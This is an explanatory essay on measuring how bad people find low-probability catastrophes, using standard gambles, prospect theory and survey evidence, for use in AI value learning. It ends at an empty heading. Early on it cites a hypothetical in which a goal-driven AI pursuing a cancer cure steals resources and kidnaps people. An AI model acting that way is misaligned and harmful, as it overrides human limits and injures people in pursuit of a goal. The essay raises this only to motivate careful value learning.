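# Eliciting human preferences over low-probability catastrophic outcomes for use in value learning

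## Why lotteries are used to measure how bad a catastrophe is

Preference elicitation means asking people questions to work out what they want and how strongly they want it. These questions are easy to write for ordinary goods, which people have bought and used, but harder to write for catastrophes. Few respondents have lived through a catastrophe, catastrophes have no market price, and decisions usually involve a small chance of the event rather than the event itself. Economists and decision theorists therefore ask about lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes, each with a stated probability. Under certain assumptions, a person's choices between lotteries reveal how much worse that person finds one outcome than another.

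The same questions matter for value learning, which is inferring what people want from their choices, ratings or behaviour so that an AI system can act on it. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, argued that hand-written goals fail because they leave out things people care about, and a strong optimiser may push whatever the goal omits to an extreme. In Soares's example, a machine's goal of curing cancer does not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on. The alternative is to train a reward model, a learned function that scores outcomes or actions for an AI system. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe two ways to do this. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which observed behaviour would be optimal. Preference-based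 reinforcement learning fits a reward function to pairwise comparisons between courses of events.

A reward model can badly misjudge a rare, severe outcome for a long time before anyone notices. If it misjudges an everyday nuisance, users see the consequences within days and can complain. Records of behaviour contain few or no catastrophes, so the model's score for a catastrophe is based on very little data. That score still affects every decision in which the system could raise or lower the risk. If the score is off by a factor of ten, the risk the system will accept for a given benefit is also off by a factor of ten.

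### Why a ranking is not enough

Nearly everyone ranks nothing bad happening above a lesser loss, and a lesser loss above a catastrophe. This ranking is all an agent needs to choose between certain outcomes, but to choose between risks it also needs to know how much worse one outcome is than another. Suppose an agent scores the three outcomes 0, −1 and −2 and picks the option with the best average score. It would accept a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe to escape the lesser loss, since an average of −0.8 is better than −1. With scores of 0, −1 and −10,000, the order is the same, but the agent would refuse any chance of catastrophe above 1 in 10,000.

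The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses two coin tosses to show that an agent acting under risk needs numbers that represent how far apart outcomes are in value, as well as their order. One toss leads to outcomes numbered 2 or 4, and the other to outcomes numbered 0 or 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss looks better. But if the numbers represent only an order, the 5 could just as well be a 10. The second toss would then average 5 and look better, even though nobody's preferences between the outcomes have changed.

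### From choices to a scale

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed using lotteries to measure those distances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the method with holidays. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. They compare Bangkok for certain with a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise, and p is adjusted until they find the two equally good. If that happens at p = 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on this person's utility scale, or at 0.75 if Amsterdam is set to 0 and Cardiff to 1.

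A question of this form, called a standard gamble or probability equivalence, asks for the probability at which a person is indifferent between a sure outcome and a lottery over a better and a worse one. The AI textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* defines an outcome's utility as this probability when the lottery is between the best and worst outcomes.

The calculation presumes that the person values a lottery at its expected utility, the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced that presumption with four conditions on preferences:

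- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person finds one at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in preference, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then mixing each of them with the same chance of some third outcome C leaves the order as it was.

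Their theorem is that a person's preferences over lotteries meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function for which the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018) gave a machine-checked proof of the theorem in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*.

The theorem leaves the zero point and unit of the utility scale arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could equally well have utilities of 1, 4 and 5. A catastrophe's utility therefore can't show how bad it is without something to compare it to. The severity ratio provides that comparison. It is the drop in utility from the status quo to the catastrophe, divided by the drop from the status quo to a stated lesser loss. It measures how many times worse the catastrophe is than the lesser loss, and it stays the same when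 the scale changes. The theorem also doesn't allow utilities to be compared between people. Two respondents may both have a severity ratio of 10,000 while one of them minds both losses far more than the other does. An AI system that serves many people therefore needs some other basis for weighing one person's losses against another's.

Continuity rules out any outcome so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking. Many people say that they would not accept any probability of death, however low, in return for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 note, and so accept a minuscule chance of being killed by a car. This reply is good for familiar personal risks but weaker for the end of a civilisation, because no everyday behaviour reveals what chance of that people would accept. If a respondent refuses every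 probability, their answers give no finite severity ratio.

### The basic inference

Suppose a respondent faces a choice between a certain lesser loss and a gamble that brings catastrophe with probability p and otherwise leaves everything as it is. The interviewer varies p until the respondent is indifferent. That value of p is the indifference risk. Write S for the status quo, L for the lesser loss and C for the catastrophe. Under expected utility, indifference means

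u(L) = p·u(C) + (1 − p)·u(S).

Subtracting both sides from u(S) gives

u(S) − u(L) = p·(u(S) − u(C)),

and so the severity ratio is 1/p. A person who is indifferent at 1 in 10,000 finds the catastrophe 10,000 times as bad as the lesser loss.

The ratio then applies to choices the respondent never saw. Suppose an AI system can take a step that removes a 1 per cent chance of the lesser loss but adds a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. If the lesser loss counts as one unit and the severity ratio is 10,000, the step removes an expected loss of 0.01 units and adds an expected loss of 10,000 × 0.000001, which is also 0.01, so the system should be indifferent. At a ratio of 1,000 it should take the step, and at 100,000 it should refuse.

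### How people depart from expected utility

All of this assumes that people's choices satisfy the four conditions. Many people's do not, and the best-known evidence is a pair of problems devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In one version, the first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a lottery with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many people take the sure money. The second choice is between a 34 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, and many of the same people choose the larger prize. The two problems differ only in a 66 per cent chance that both options share, which pays $2,400 in the first problem and nothing in the second. Independence implies that this shared part should make no difference, so no utility function reproduces both choices.

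*Prospect theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) offered a different account of how people choose, and *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) revised it into the version that most later work uses. In this account, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often the status quo, and each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. They also give losses more weight than equal gains, which is called loss aversion and is measured by the factor λ. Finally, they multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability. These weights come from a probability weighting function w(p), where p is the outcome's probability, and w(p) is typically above p for small probabilities and below p for moderate and large ones.

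The 1992 version of prospect theory is rank-dependent, meaning that an outcome's weight depends on its rank from worst to best as well as on its probability. In a lottery with equal one-in-six chances of losing $5, $3 and $1, the $5 loss gets weight w(1/6). The $3 loss gets w(1/3) − w(1/6), the amount by which including it raises the weight of losing at least that much, and the $1 loss gets w(1/2) − w(1/3). Tversky and Kahneman adopted this scheme because weighting each probability separately can rank a lottery above another that is better in every respect. A catastrophe is the worst outcome in its lottery, so its decision weight is just w(p), where p is its probability.

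To measure the functions, Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students for three one-hour sessions each. A computer displayed a lottery beside a series of sure amounts, and the students chose between the lottery and each amount. The point at which they switched gave the certainty equivalent, the sure outcome a person finds exactly as good as the lottery. The main set had 56 lotteries with two money outcomes, no larger than $400, at probabilities from 1 to 99 per cent. To these data they fitted the curve

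w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ = 1 gives back plain probabilities and smaller values bend the curve more. The median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses (they write δ for the latter). The median λ was 2.25, and the median exponent for diminishing sensitivity was 0.88, so a loss of x dollars has the value −2.25·x^0.88. With the median for losses, a 5 per cent chance gets a weight of about 0.11.

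These medians are now used well beyond the original study. *Humanline* (2025), on the alignment of generative models, takes the 1992 forms to describe most people in human studies, but the evidence is narrower than that. Tversky and Kahneman vouch for the fit only at probabilities between 5 and 95 per cent, and warn that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the full predicted pattern, which includes caution towards small chances of loss. The other three mostly gambled when the chance of loss was small. The loss aversion figure of 2.25 also looks high beside later work. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists meta-analyses with averages of 1.31 for financial lotteries and 1.49 to 1.73 for consumer choices, and a more recent one, by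 Brown and colleagues, with an average between those figures and 2.25.

A second formula is about as common. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, proposed

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α), with α between 0 and 1,

where a smaller α again means more distortion. Whatever the value of α, the curve crosses the line w(p) = p at 1/e, or about 37 per cent; it lies above the line to the left of that point and below it to the right. Prelec derived the formula from conditions on preferences instead of choosing it for its fit. Suppose someone finds $10,000 for certain as good as a one-in-two chance of $30,000. Under expected utility this person must find a one-in-two chance of $10,000 as good as a one-in-four chance of $30,000. In Prelec's example a one-in-six chance is enough, because the difference between small chances feels slighter than the difference between certainty and a coin toss.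 Prelec's main condition is that this kind of discrepancy persists, with suitably adjusted prizes, when winning takes several successes in a row. Over the middle of the range the two formulas give similar curves, and with α at 0.65 Prelec's gives a 5 per cent chance a weight of 0.13.

### One answer, two unknowns

Probability weighting changes the severity ratio implied by an indifference risk. Under expected utility, the ratio is 1/p. With probability weighting, it is 1/w(p) if the respondent takes the status quo as the reference point, because the lesser loss and the catastrophe are then both losses and λ cancels. For an indifference risk of 5 per cent, expected utility gives a ratio of 20, while the 1992 median for losses gives about 9. If the respondent instead treats the sure loss as already suffered, escaping it counts as a gain, λ no longer cancels, and the same medians give about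 4 (leaving the 0.88 exponent aside). Nothing in the respondent's answer indicates which of these three ratios to use.

At 1 in 10,000 there is more room for error. Suppose two people both name that figure. One treats probabilities at face value and finds the catastrophe 10,000 times as bad as the lesser loss. The other finds it only 1,000 times as bad but gives a 1 in 10,000 chance the weight of 1 in 1,000. Asking them the same question again, more carefully or with more money at stake, would not distinguish them, because their answers depend only on the product of weight and severity.

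The same problem affects reward learning. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain that the usual model of human choice in reward learning makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(β·E[U]), where E[U] is the option's expected utility and β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. This formula allows for random errors, which average out over many answers, but a person who overweights small chances errs in the same direction every time, and the learner mistakes that error for part of the person's utility. Having the learner infer people's biases along with their preferences does not automatically help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that even a preference for simpler explanations cannot rule out some absurd ones that fit the behaviour equally well, such as that people are trying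 to get what they do not want.

Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, simulated the problem with a robot that moves among pedestrians, where collisions are rare but serious. Some simulated users compared the robot's possible actions by expected utility, and others by prospect theory. One learner assumed expected utility, while a second estimated probability weighting and loss aversion together with the reward. When users followed prospect theory, the first learner kept choosing worse actions by the users' standards as the comparisons accumulated, while the second steadily improved. When users followed expected utility, the first learner did better, because the second's extra parameters only slowed learning. The study had no human participants, and the second learner had the advantage of assuming the model that generated its data. Tung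 and colleagues also used Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 median parameter estimates in Prelec's weighting formula, although those estimates were made for a different formula. This matters little at a probability of 5 per cent, where Prelec's formula gives losses a weight of 0.12 and Tversky and Kahneman's gives 0.11.

Researchers disagree about whether an AI system should remove the probability weighting, since some of it may be part of what the person wants. Measuring severity alone requires a value for w(1/10,000), which can be estimated from the same respondent's other choices or taken from averages measured on other people.

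## Describing the catastrophe and its probability to respondents

Converting an indifference risk into a severity ratio assumes that the respondent pictured the same catastrophe as the interviewer and understood the stated probability. Survey researchers have found problems with both assumptions. Correcting for probability weighting afterwards cannot fix these problems, because w(p) describes how a person weights a probability they have understood.

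### Whose death, and how many

The catastrophe can be the respondent's own death, the deaths of many people, or human extinction. Economists who study safety have asked people about their own deaths for decades, so researchers can compare new answers with earlier ones. But a person's fear of dying is a poor guide to how bad they would find the end of a civilisation.

For larger catastrophes, researchers must also choose whether respondents answer for themselves or for society. In a paper in *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children's Health Issues* (1999), the proceedings of a US Environmental Protection Agency workshop, Alan Krupnick and coauthors give the example of a programme that cuts a state's road deaths from 1,000 to 900 a year. What people would pay for it probably includes the value they put on other people's safety, so Krupnick and coauthors want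 questions about the respondent's own risk alone. The same problem applies to an AI system that adds up many people's answers, since concern for others could be counted twice, once in the answer of the person who cares and again in the answer of the person they care about. With extinction, though, a question about one's own risk leaves out the loss of all later generations. It seems safer to ask both questions and keep the answers separate.

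In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted a thought experiment by Derek Parfit to study how bad people find extinction. Respondents ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which step was worse, from no catastrophe to 80 per cent dead or from 80 per cent dead to everyone dead. Schubert and colleagues classed those who chose the second step as finding extinction uniquely bad. Other groups read altered versions of the outcomes. The percentages below are shares of those who gave the expected ranking.

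| Version | What respondents read | UK public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23 | 19 | 37 |
| Animals | It kills 80% or 100% of zebras | 44 | 35 | – |
| Sterilisation | It leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children | 47 | 29 | – |
| Salience | Control, plus a request to consider the long-term consequences | 50 | 39 | – |
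| Utopia | Unless everyone dies, humanity has a very long and far better future | 77 | 67 | 77 |

The second step is worse than the first exactly when extinction is more than twice as bad as the death of 80 per cent, which is a severity ratio above 2. About three quarters of the British control group gave answers that imply a lower ratio. Under expected utility, someone with a ratio below 2 would accept a coin toss between extinction and no catastrophe to avoid the certain death of 80 per cent. Schubert and colleagues did not offer this gamble, and many people might well refuse it. Their judgements of badness would then imply a different ratio from their choices between lotteries.

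Schubert and colleagues attribute the low share of control participants who found extinction uniquely bad to their focus on the victims. Near-extinction kills almost as many people as extinction, so someone who thinks mainly of the deaths sees little difference between the two. The zebra and sterilisation versions weaken that focus, and more people find extinction uniquely bad, although the rise in the American sterilisation group fell just short of statistical significance.

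On balance, the salience version looks like the best default. The bare version avoids suggesting ideas to respondents, but many of them then don't consider the future. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, which is weak evidence that the bare version understates considered views. Of 28 people devoted to reducing extinction risk who read the bare version and gave the expected ranking, 24 found extinction uniquely bad without any reminder. The only fact the salience version adds is that humanity can recover from a partial catastrophe but not from extinction, which is arguably part of what the words mean. It also tells respondents to consider long-term consequences, which may hint at the answer the researchers hope for. The utopian version describes a different outcome, and an interviewer should use it only to learn what people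 think of losing such a future.

A description may also have to state how many people would live in the lost future, and for how long. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, found that people prefer a long future with few people alive at once, such as a million at a time for 300,000 years, to a shorter one. They take this as a sign that people value humanity's continuation beyond the welfare of the people in it. Such attitudes may be hard to change by argument. In a separate set of studies with 2,147 Americans and Chinese, *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) found that people's ranking of extinction prevention among other social issues stayed relatively fixed when they were given reasons to change it. The American respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5 per cent.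 Someone who believes this may find it hard to accept a scenario that puts the risk at 1 in 10,000, so the interviewer should say whether the stated risk replaces the existing one or adds to it.

The ranking question also serves as a comprehension check, which 17 per cent of the British control group failed. Failing should not automatically exclude a respondent. Among Oxford students who read the control version, 34 per cent failed, and it seems unlikely that a third of them misread three short sentences. Some may think that a world with 80 per cent of its people dead is worse than an empty one. Interviewers can distinguish that view from a mistake by asking respondents to explain unexpected rankings.

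### A sure small toll or a small chance of a large one

Researchers can put respondents in the position of a government and have them choose between distributions of deaths, instead of asking them how bad a catastrophe is. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reviews this work and defines catastrophe aversion as a preference for the less spread-out of two distributions with the same expected number of deaths. It uses an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who imagines three environmental problems: a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people die, an even chance that 400 die, and the certainty that 200 die. The expected toll is 200 in every case. Sunstein would have the government deal with the first problem before the others, because he considers losing 200 million people more than a million times as bad as losing 200.

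Of 19 sets of results that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 show people accepting the more catastrophic option, three show aversion to it, and three are mixed. In a study by Baruch Fischhoff, at least 70 per cent of people chose the gamble over the sure loss in every version, with tolls ranging from 100 to 100,000 deaths. *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion* (Rheinberger, 2010) found no risk aversion among either lay people or hazard experts in two tasks with 1 to 100 potential deaths.

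Suppose someone prefers a 1 in 1,000 chance of 100,000 deaths to 100 certain deaths. If they maximize expected utility, they consider 100,000 deaths less than 1,000 times as bad as 100 deaths, so badness grows more slowly than the number of deaths. If they overweight small chances, the true ratio is even lower, because they chose the gamble although it seemed worse to them than it was. If they ignored the small chance, their choice doesn't show how bad they consider 100,000 deaths.

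Extending these results to real catastrophes would be rash because most of the studies involve fewer than 1,000 deaths, respondents face no consequence for a wrong answer, and few people have ever had to choose on behalf of a society. Wording also strongly affects answers. In a problem posed by Tversky and Kahneman, an unusual disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. When the options gave numbers of deaths, 78 per cent of people chose a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths over 400 certain deaths. When the same options gave numbers of lives saved, 72 per cent chose the certain outcome. An interviewer can state both the deaths and the survivors for each option, then repeat one question later in terms of survivors alone. If a respondent switches, the wording has affected their choice, so their first answer is a poor basis for a severity ratio.

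A preference for concentrated deaths can be reasonable, however. Thomas Schelling, an economist, considered a family of four choosing among four aircraft, knowing that one is defective but not which. Each member's chance of survival is the same however they divide themselves up, but if they fly together, a crash leaves hardly anyone to grieve. The US President and Vice President, by contrast, travel separately because the country needs one of them to survive. Respondents who know only the number of deaths must guess which case the catastrophe more closely resembles, so the description should state who would die and what would remain.

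### Several risks at once

An AI system may affect several catastrophic risks together, and an interviewer can ask about each risk separately or about the total. The two approaches differ because of how the risks combine. If any one of several independent catastrophes would end humanity, the probability that humanity survives is the product of the probabilities of surviving each one.

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, give an example with two catastrophes, which humanity has a 4 per cent and a 40 per cent chance of surviving. One project would raise the first chance from 4 to 9 per cent, and another would raise the second from 40 to 80 per cent. The first project is better because it more than doubles one of the chances, while the second project only doubles the other. Humanity's overall chance of survival would be 9% × 40% = 3.6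 per cent with the first project and 4% × 80% = 3.2 per cent with the second. The second project nevertheless looks eight times as good, because it adds 40 percentage points rather than 5.

The general problem is to divide a budget among risks to maximise the product of the terms s + a·v, where s is the chance of surviving a risk with no spending, v is the money spent on it, and a is the gain in survival probability per dollar. An extra dollar spent on a risk raises the product by a fraction a/(s + a·v). It is therefore best to spend first on the risk with the lowest s/a, until its (s + a·v)/a reaches the next-lowest s/a, and then to share further money between those two risks, adding others in the same way. If two risks have the same a, the one humanity is less likely to survive without spending should get more money.

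Elga and colleagues put 2,072 participants in charge of an imaginary organisation with $100 million to divide among three risks. On average, people spread the money too evenly. Entropy, a measure of evenness that would be about 1.10 for an equal split, averaged 1.03 for their allocations and 0.83 for the best ones. Participants correctly gave more money to the risks on which it achieved more, but they gave too little to the risks with low chances of survival. A simple formula fitted to their choices had a sensitivity to survival chances of 0.97, compared with 3.63 when fitted to the best allocations. Rewording the problem in terms of survival did not help, and neither did showing participants the factor by which full funding would multiply each survival chance.

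Elga and colleagues drew their survival probabilities from between 1 and 99 per cent, but the difficulty almost disappears for very small risks. With three independent risks of 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one occurs is 2.9997 in 10,000, so adding them to get 3 in 10,000 is accurate enough. Multiplying the survival probabilities matters when the total risk is large, as it can be if an AI system repeats a slightly risky action thousands of times.

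Separate questions are still useful for showing which catastrophe a person minds most. For a choice between policies, Elga and colleagues recommend showing people complete plans, each labelled with its effect on the total risk, so that nobody has to combine the figures. The interviewer can first ask for the chance of surviving two independent disasters when the chance of surviving each is one half. People who don't answer one quarter have not understood how the risks combine, though passing a check does not guarantee understanding. In the first experiment, 35 per cent of people failed the attention trial, compared with 34 per cent with the survival wording and 59 per cent with the multiplying factors. The allocations above come only from those who passed.

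### Making a small probability mean something

Much of the evidence on how people read small probabilities comes from willingness-to-pay surveys, which ask what people would pay for a lower risk of death. Standard theory implies that twice the risk reduction is worth about twice the money, as long as the sums are small relative to a person's income. James Hammitt and John Graham tested this with questions about car air bags. Krupnick and coauthors report in the EPA proceedings that people would pay only 23 per cent more for a reduction of 10 in 10,000 than for one of 5 in 10,000. They would pay 6 per cent more for a reduction of 15 in 10,000 than for one of 10 in 10,000, while theory implies about 50 per cent more. An earlier British survey found no significant difference between what people would pay to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying on a bus trip and what they would pay to remove a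 7 in 100,000 risk.

Some respondents have trouble comparing small probabilities. In Hammitt and Graham's survey, 32 per cent did not know that 5 in 100,000 is smaller than 1 in 10,000. Krupnick and coauthors report that surveys can largely avoid this error by giving every risk the same denominator. Other respondents may understand the fractions but still treat all such risks as equally "small". They might name an indifference risk of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 more or less at random, which would change the severity ratio by a factor of ten.

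Visual aids convey small probabilities better than numbers alone. Phaedra Corso, with Hammitt and Graham, surveyed the American public by telephone and mailed most participants a visual aid beforehand. They asked about a side-impact air bag that lowered the yearly risk of dying in a car crash to 1.5 in 10,000. They told some participants that their risk without it was 2.0 in 10,000 and others that it was 2.5, so the air bag removed twice as much risk for the second group. One aid was a sheet of 25,000 dots. Two others were risk ladders, one with a linear scale and one with a logarithmic scale. Both ladders included familiar risks, such as dying in a fire (1.5 in 100,000), and a comparison of a 1 in 10,000 risk to one death in a small town.

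In preliminary results from 1,104 interviews, reported in the EPA proceedings, people offered the larger risk reduction would pay 1.92 times as much as those offered the smaller one when shown the dots, 1.65 times with the logarithmic ladder, 1.37 times with the linear ladder and 1.10 times with no aid. The ideal ratio is about 2. The standard errors imply 95 per cent intervals of roughly 1.3 to 2.9 for the dots and 1.1 to 2.4 for the logarithmic ladder, which are too wide to show which of the two works better. In the published analysis, *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction*, Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001) found that people responded to the size of the reduction with any of the three aids but not without one. The response was consistent with proportionality for the dots and the logarithmic ladder, but not for the linear ladder. Hammitt and Graham had earlier tried a verbal comparison, likening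 a yearly risk of 20 in 100,000 to 105 minutes in a year, but it did not make people more sensitive to the size of the risk.

For probabilities around 1 in 10,000, either of the two better aids, the dots or the logarithmic ladder, is a sensible choice. Respondents don't need to understand scales to read the dots, but a sheet holds only 25,000 of them, so showing a one-in-a-million chance would take 40 sheets. A logarithmic ladder needs only one more rung for each factor of ten. Nobody in these experiments had to judge risks of extinction, so the aids' advantage over bare numbers may be smaller for those risks.

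A later experiment comes closer to the problem in value learning. In *Human decision making in black swan situations*, Perfors and Van Dam (2018) gave 519 Americans between 3,000 and 7,000 points, worth ten cents per thousand, and offered them two options. In one condition, only the riskier option carried a chance of losing everything, and that chance was very small. In the other, both options could wipe out the points, with a probability of 15 in 10,000 for the riskier option and 1 in 10,000 for the safer one. They set the gains so that, in both conditions, the riskier option had the higher expected value below 5,000 points and the safer option had the higher expected value above that.

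People slightly preferred the safer option when it carried no risk of catastrophe. When both options carried that risk, a clear majority chose the riskier one, which offered a larger gain. The number of points they stood to lose made no noticeable difference. Perfors and Van Dam conclude that people noticed whether a catastrophic risk was present but may not have registered a fifteenfold difference in its size. The stakes were small (7,000 points came to 70 cents), so the pattern may not hold for larger losses. If it does, a severity ratio will depend on whether one option or both could bring the catastrophe, which the question format partly determines.

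Repetition did not make the difference between the risks clear to people either. When asked to set a policy for 2,000 rounds, most people chose the same option for every round, and when both options were dangerous, slightly more of them chose the riskier one. The chance of losing everything at least once in 2,000 rounds is about 95 per cent when the risk per round is 15 in 10,000, compared with 18 per cent when it is 1 in 10,000. Players who lost everything could rebuild their points afterwards.

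Participants had to correctly answer questions about the task, their points and their pay before choosing, but they were not asked which option was more likely to ruin them. They could therefore pass the check while misunderstanding the one point that mattered. A better check is to ask respondents which of two risks is larger and by how many times. Survey designers can also give two random groups different risk reductions, as Corso and colleagues did, but that test only shows whether people respond to the size of the reduction on average. To find the individuals who don't, an interviewer has to ask the same person about both reductions, which prompts some people to answer consistently just for the sake of consistency.

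### Telling people the odds or letting them sample

Outside surveys, people often learn about risks from experience, and they then choose differently than when they read a description. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students choices between pairs of money lotteries. Half of them read the outcomes and probabilities. The other half learned about the lotteries by pressing two unlabelled buttons, each of which drew one outcome at a time, as often as they liked before choosing. One choice was between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. Of the students who read the odds, 36 per cent took the gamble, compared with 72 per cent of those who sampled. The students who sampled seemed to give the rare loss too little weight, while those who read the odds seemed to give it too much.

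Much of this gap comes from small samples. The median student pressed the buttons a total of 15 times per problem, and 78 per cent saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability would predict. Many never saw it, so they could hardly have taken it into account. Even after 10,000 draws each, 37 per cent of people would never see an event with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring on each draw.

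*Experience and rationality under risk* (Aydogan and Gao, 2020) removed the sampling error. Each lottery was an urn of 20 balls on a computer screen, and participants in the sampling group had to draw every ball, without replacement, before choosing, so they saw the exact proportions. Aydogan and Gao had first measured how each of their 89 students valued different sums of money. They could then offer each student a choice between the lottery and a sure amount that the student would value equally if they did not distort probabilities. Students who took the lottery were overweighting the chance of the better prize, and those who refused it were underweighting that chance.

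Students who read the contents of the urn overweighted chances of 5 and 10 per cent, as prospect theory predicts. Students who drew the balls gave rare outcomes less weight than the readers did, but did not reliably underweight them. Their results leaned towards underweighting for a 10 per cent chance and were close to neutral for 5 per cent. The choices most like a catastrophe offered a 95 per cent chance of the better prize, so the rare outcome was the bad one. In these choices, the readers clearly overweighted the bad outcome, and the students who drew the balls showed some sign of doing the same. However, every prize was a gain, and no probability was below 5 per cent.

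Aydogan and Gao also explain why earlier studies seemed to find a reversal. Apart from sampling error, people who draw only a few times don't know the true odds, or even whether they have seen every outcome, and many dislike unknown odds. Averaging across people can also lower the apparent weight given to a rare event. Suppose the true chance is 10 per cent and each person draws five times. Half see the event once and act on a chance of 20 per cent, while the other half never see it and act on zero. With Tversky and Kahneman's median curve for losses, the average weight is about 0.13, although each person would give a known 10 per cent chance a weight of 0.17.

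For catastrophes, the only practical choice is to describe the probability rather than have respondents sample outcomes. Each ball in Aydogan and Gao's experiment stayed on the screen for 1.5 seconds, so an urn of 10,000 would take more than four hours. But sampling seems to bring choices closer to the stated odds, so a short session with 20 balls could serve as practice before the real questions. Asking respondents afterwards how many of the balls carried the bad outcome would catch those who lost count. After a written description, the equivalent check is to ask how many people out of 100,000 would suffer the outcome.

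The right correction for a survey's answers also depends on how the survey presents probabilities. On a scale where 1 means full sensitivity to changes in probability, Aydogan and Gao estimate 0.43 for students who read the odds and 0.61 for those who learned them by drawing balls, though with so few students the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, a population-average correction estimated from printed percentages would overcorrect the answers of people who drew balls.

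## Finding the point of indifference

The interviewer obtains an indifference risk by looking for two options that a respondent finds equally good. One option can be certain, or both can be risky, and the interviewer can vary either a probability or the size of a loss. All these versions should give the same severity ratio if the respondent maximises expected utility, but in experiments they give different ratios.

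This section uses one example throughout. The status quo S is ordinary life, the lesser loss L is a ten-day national power cut, and the catastrophe C is a pandemic that kills everyone. D(L) is the drop in utility from S to L, and D(C) is the drop from S to C, so the severity ratio is D(C)/D(L). Suppose the respondent's true ratio is 10,000.

### The questions and their equations

In a standard gamble, the respondent chooses between the certain power cut and a chance p of the pandemic. The interviewer starts with a p that nearly everyone would refuse, such as 1 in 10, then tries one so small that most people would accept it, and narrows the range until the respondent finds it hard to choose. At that point D(L) = p·D(C), so the ratio D(C)/D(L) is 1/p, and the respondent in the example should stop at 1 in 10,000. Stopping at 2 in 10,000 would halve the ratio, and the air bag surveys suggest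 that, without a visual aid, many people barely distinguish risks that close together.

Many people also refuse any trade. Jones-Lee and Spackman (2013), in *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*, describe a 1991 British survey in which 409 people answered standard gambles about road injuries. The respondents imagined a treatment that would cure the injury at once if it worked and kill them if it failed. Seventy-five per cent would not accept any added risk of death to cure an injury with a slow but full recovery, and 41 per cent would not accept any to cure one that left some permanent disability.

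To find a certainty equivalent, the interviewer fixes the chance of the pandemic, say at 1 in 10,000, and varies the length x of the power cut until

u(x days) = p·u(C) + (1 − p)·u(S), or D(x days) = p·D(C).

The respondent in the example answers ten days. They have only one small probability to grasp, and they answer in days, a familiar unit. But someone who treats 1 in 10,000 as zero won't accept even a short power cut to be rid of the risk, and the equation then makes the pandemic look harmless. Any answer other than ten days requires a second measurement, of how bad that power cut is compared with a ten-day one. A respondent who says 40 days finds the pandemic 10,000 times as bad as a 40-day power cut. If every day is equally bad, that makes it 40,000 times as bad as a ten-day one. If the later days are worse, because food and fuel have run out, the ratio is higher.

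In a lottery equivalent, neither option offers a sure outcome. The respondent compares a chance q of the power cut with a chance r of the pandemic, and in both cases life otherwise goes on as before. The interviewer fixes q and varies r until

q·u(L) + (1 − q)·u(S) = r·u(C) + (1 − r)·u(S), or q·D(L) = r·D(C),

so the ratio is q/r. With q at one half, the respondent should stop at 1 in 20,000. Getting rid of the sure outcome has made the small probability even smaller, and lowering q shrinks it further. At a q of 10 per cent, the respondent has to judge a risk of 1 in 100,000.

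Another way to make both options risky is to add some chance of the catastrophe to each. The respondent then chooses between the power cut with a background chance b of the pandemic and no power cut with a higher chance p. Indifference means

b·u(C) + (1 − b)·u(L) = p·u(C) + (1 − p)·u(S),

and the ratio is (1 − b)/(p − b). With b at 1 in 10,000, the respondent should stop at almost exactly 2 in 10,000. Small slips now matter a great deal, because stopping at 3 in 10,000 gives a ratio of about 5,000 and stopping at 1.1 in 10,000 gives about 100,000. When both options could ruin them, the players in Perfors and Van Dam's points game hardly seemed to notice a fifteenfold difference in risk, so a doubling may well escape people too.

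### Price lists, bisection and adaptive questions

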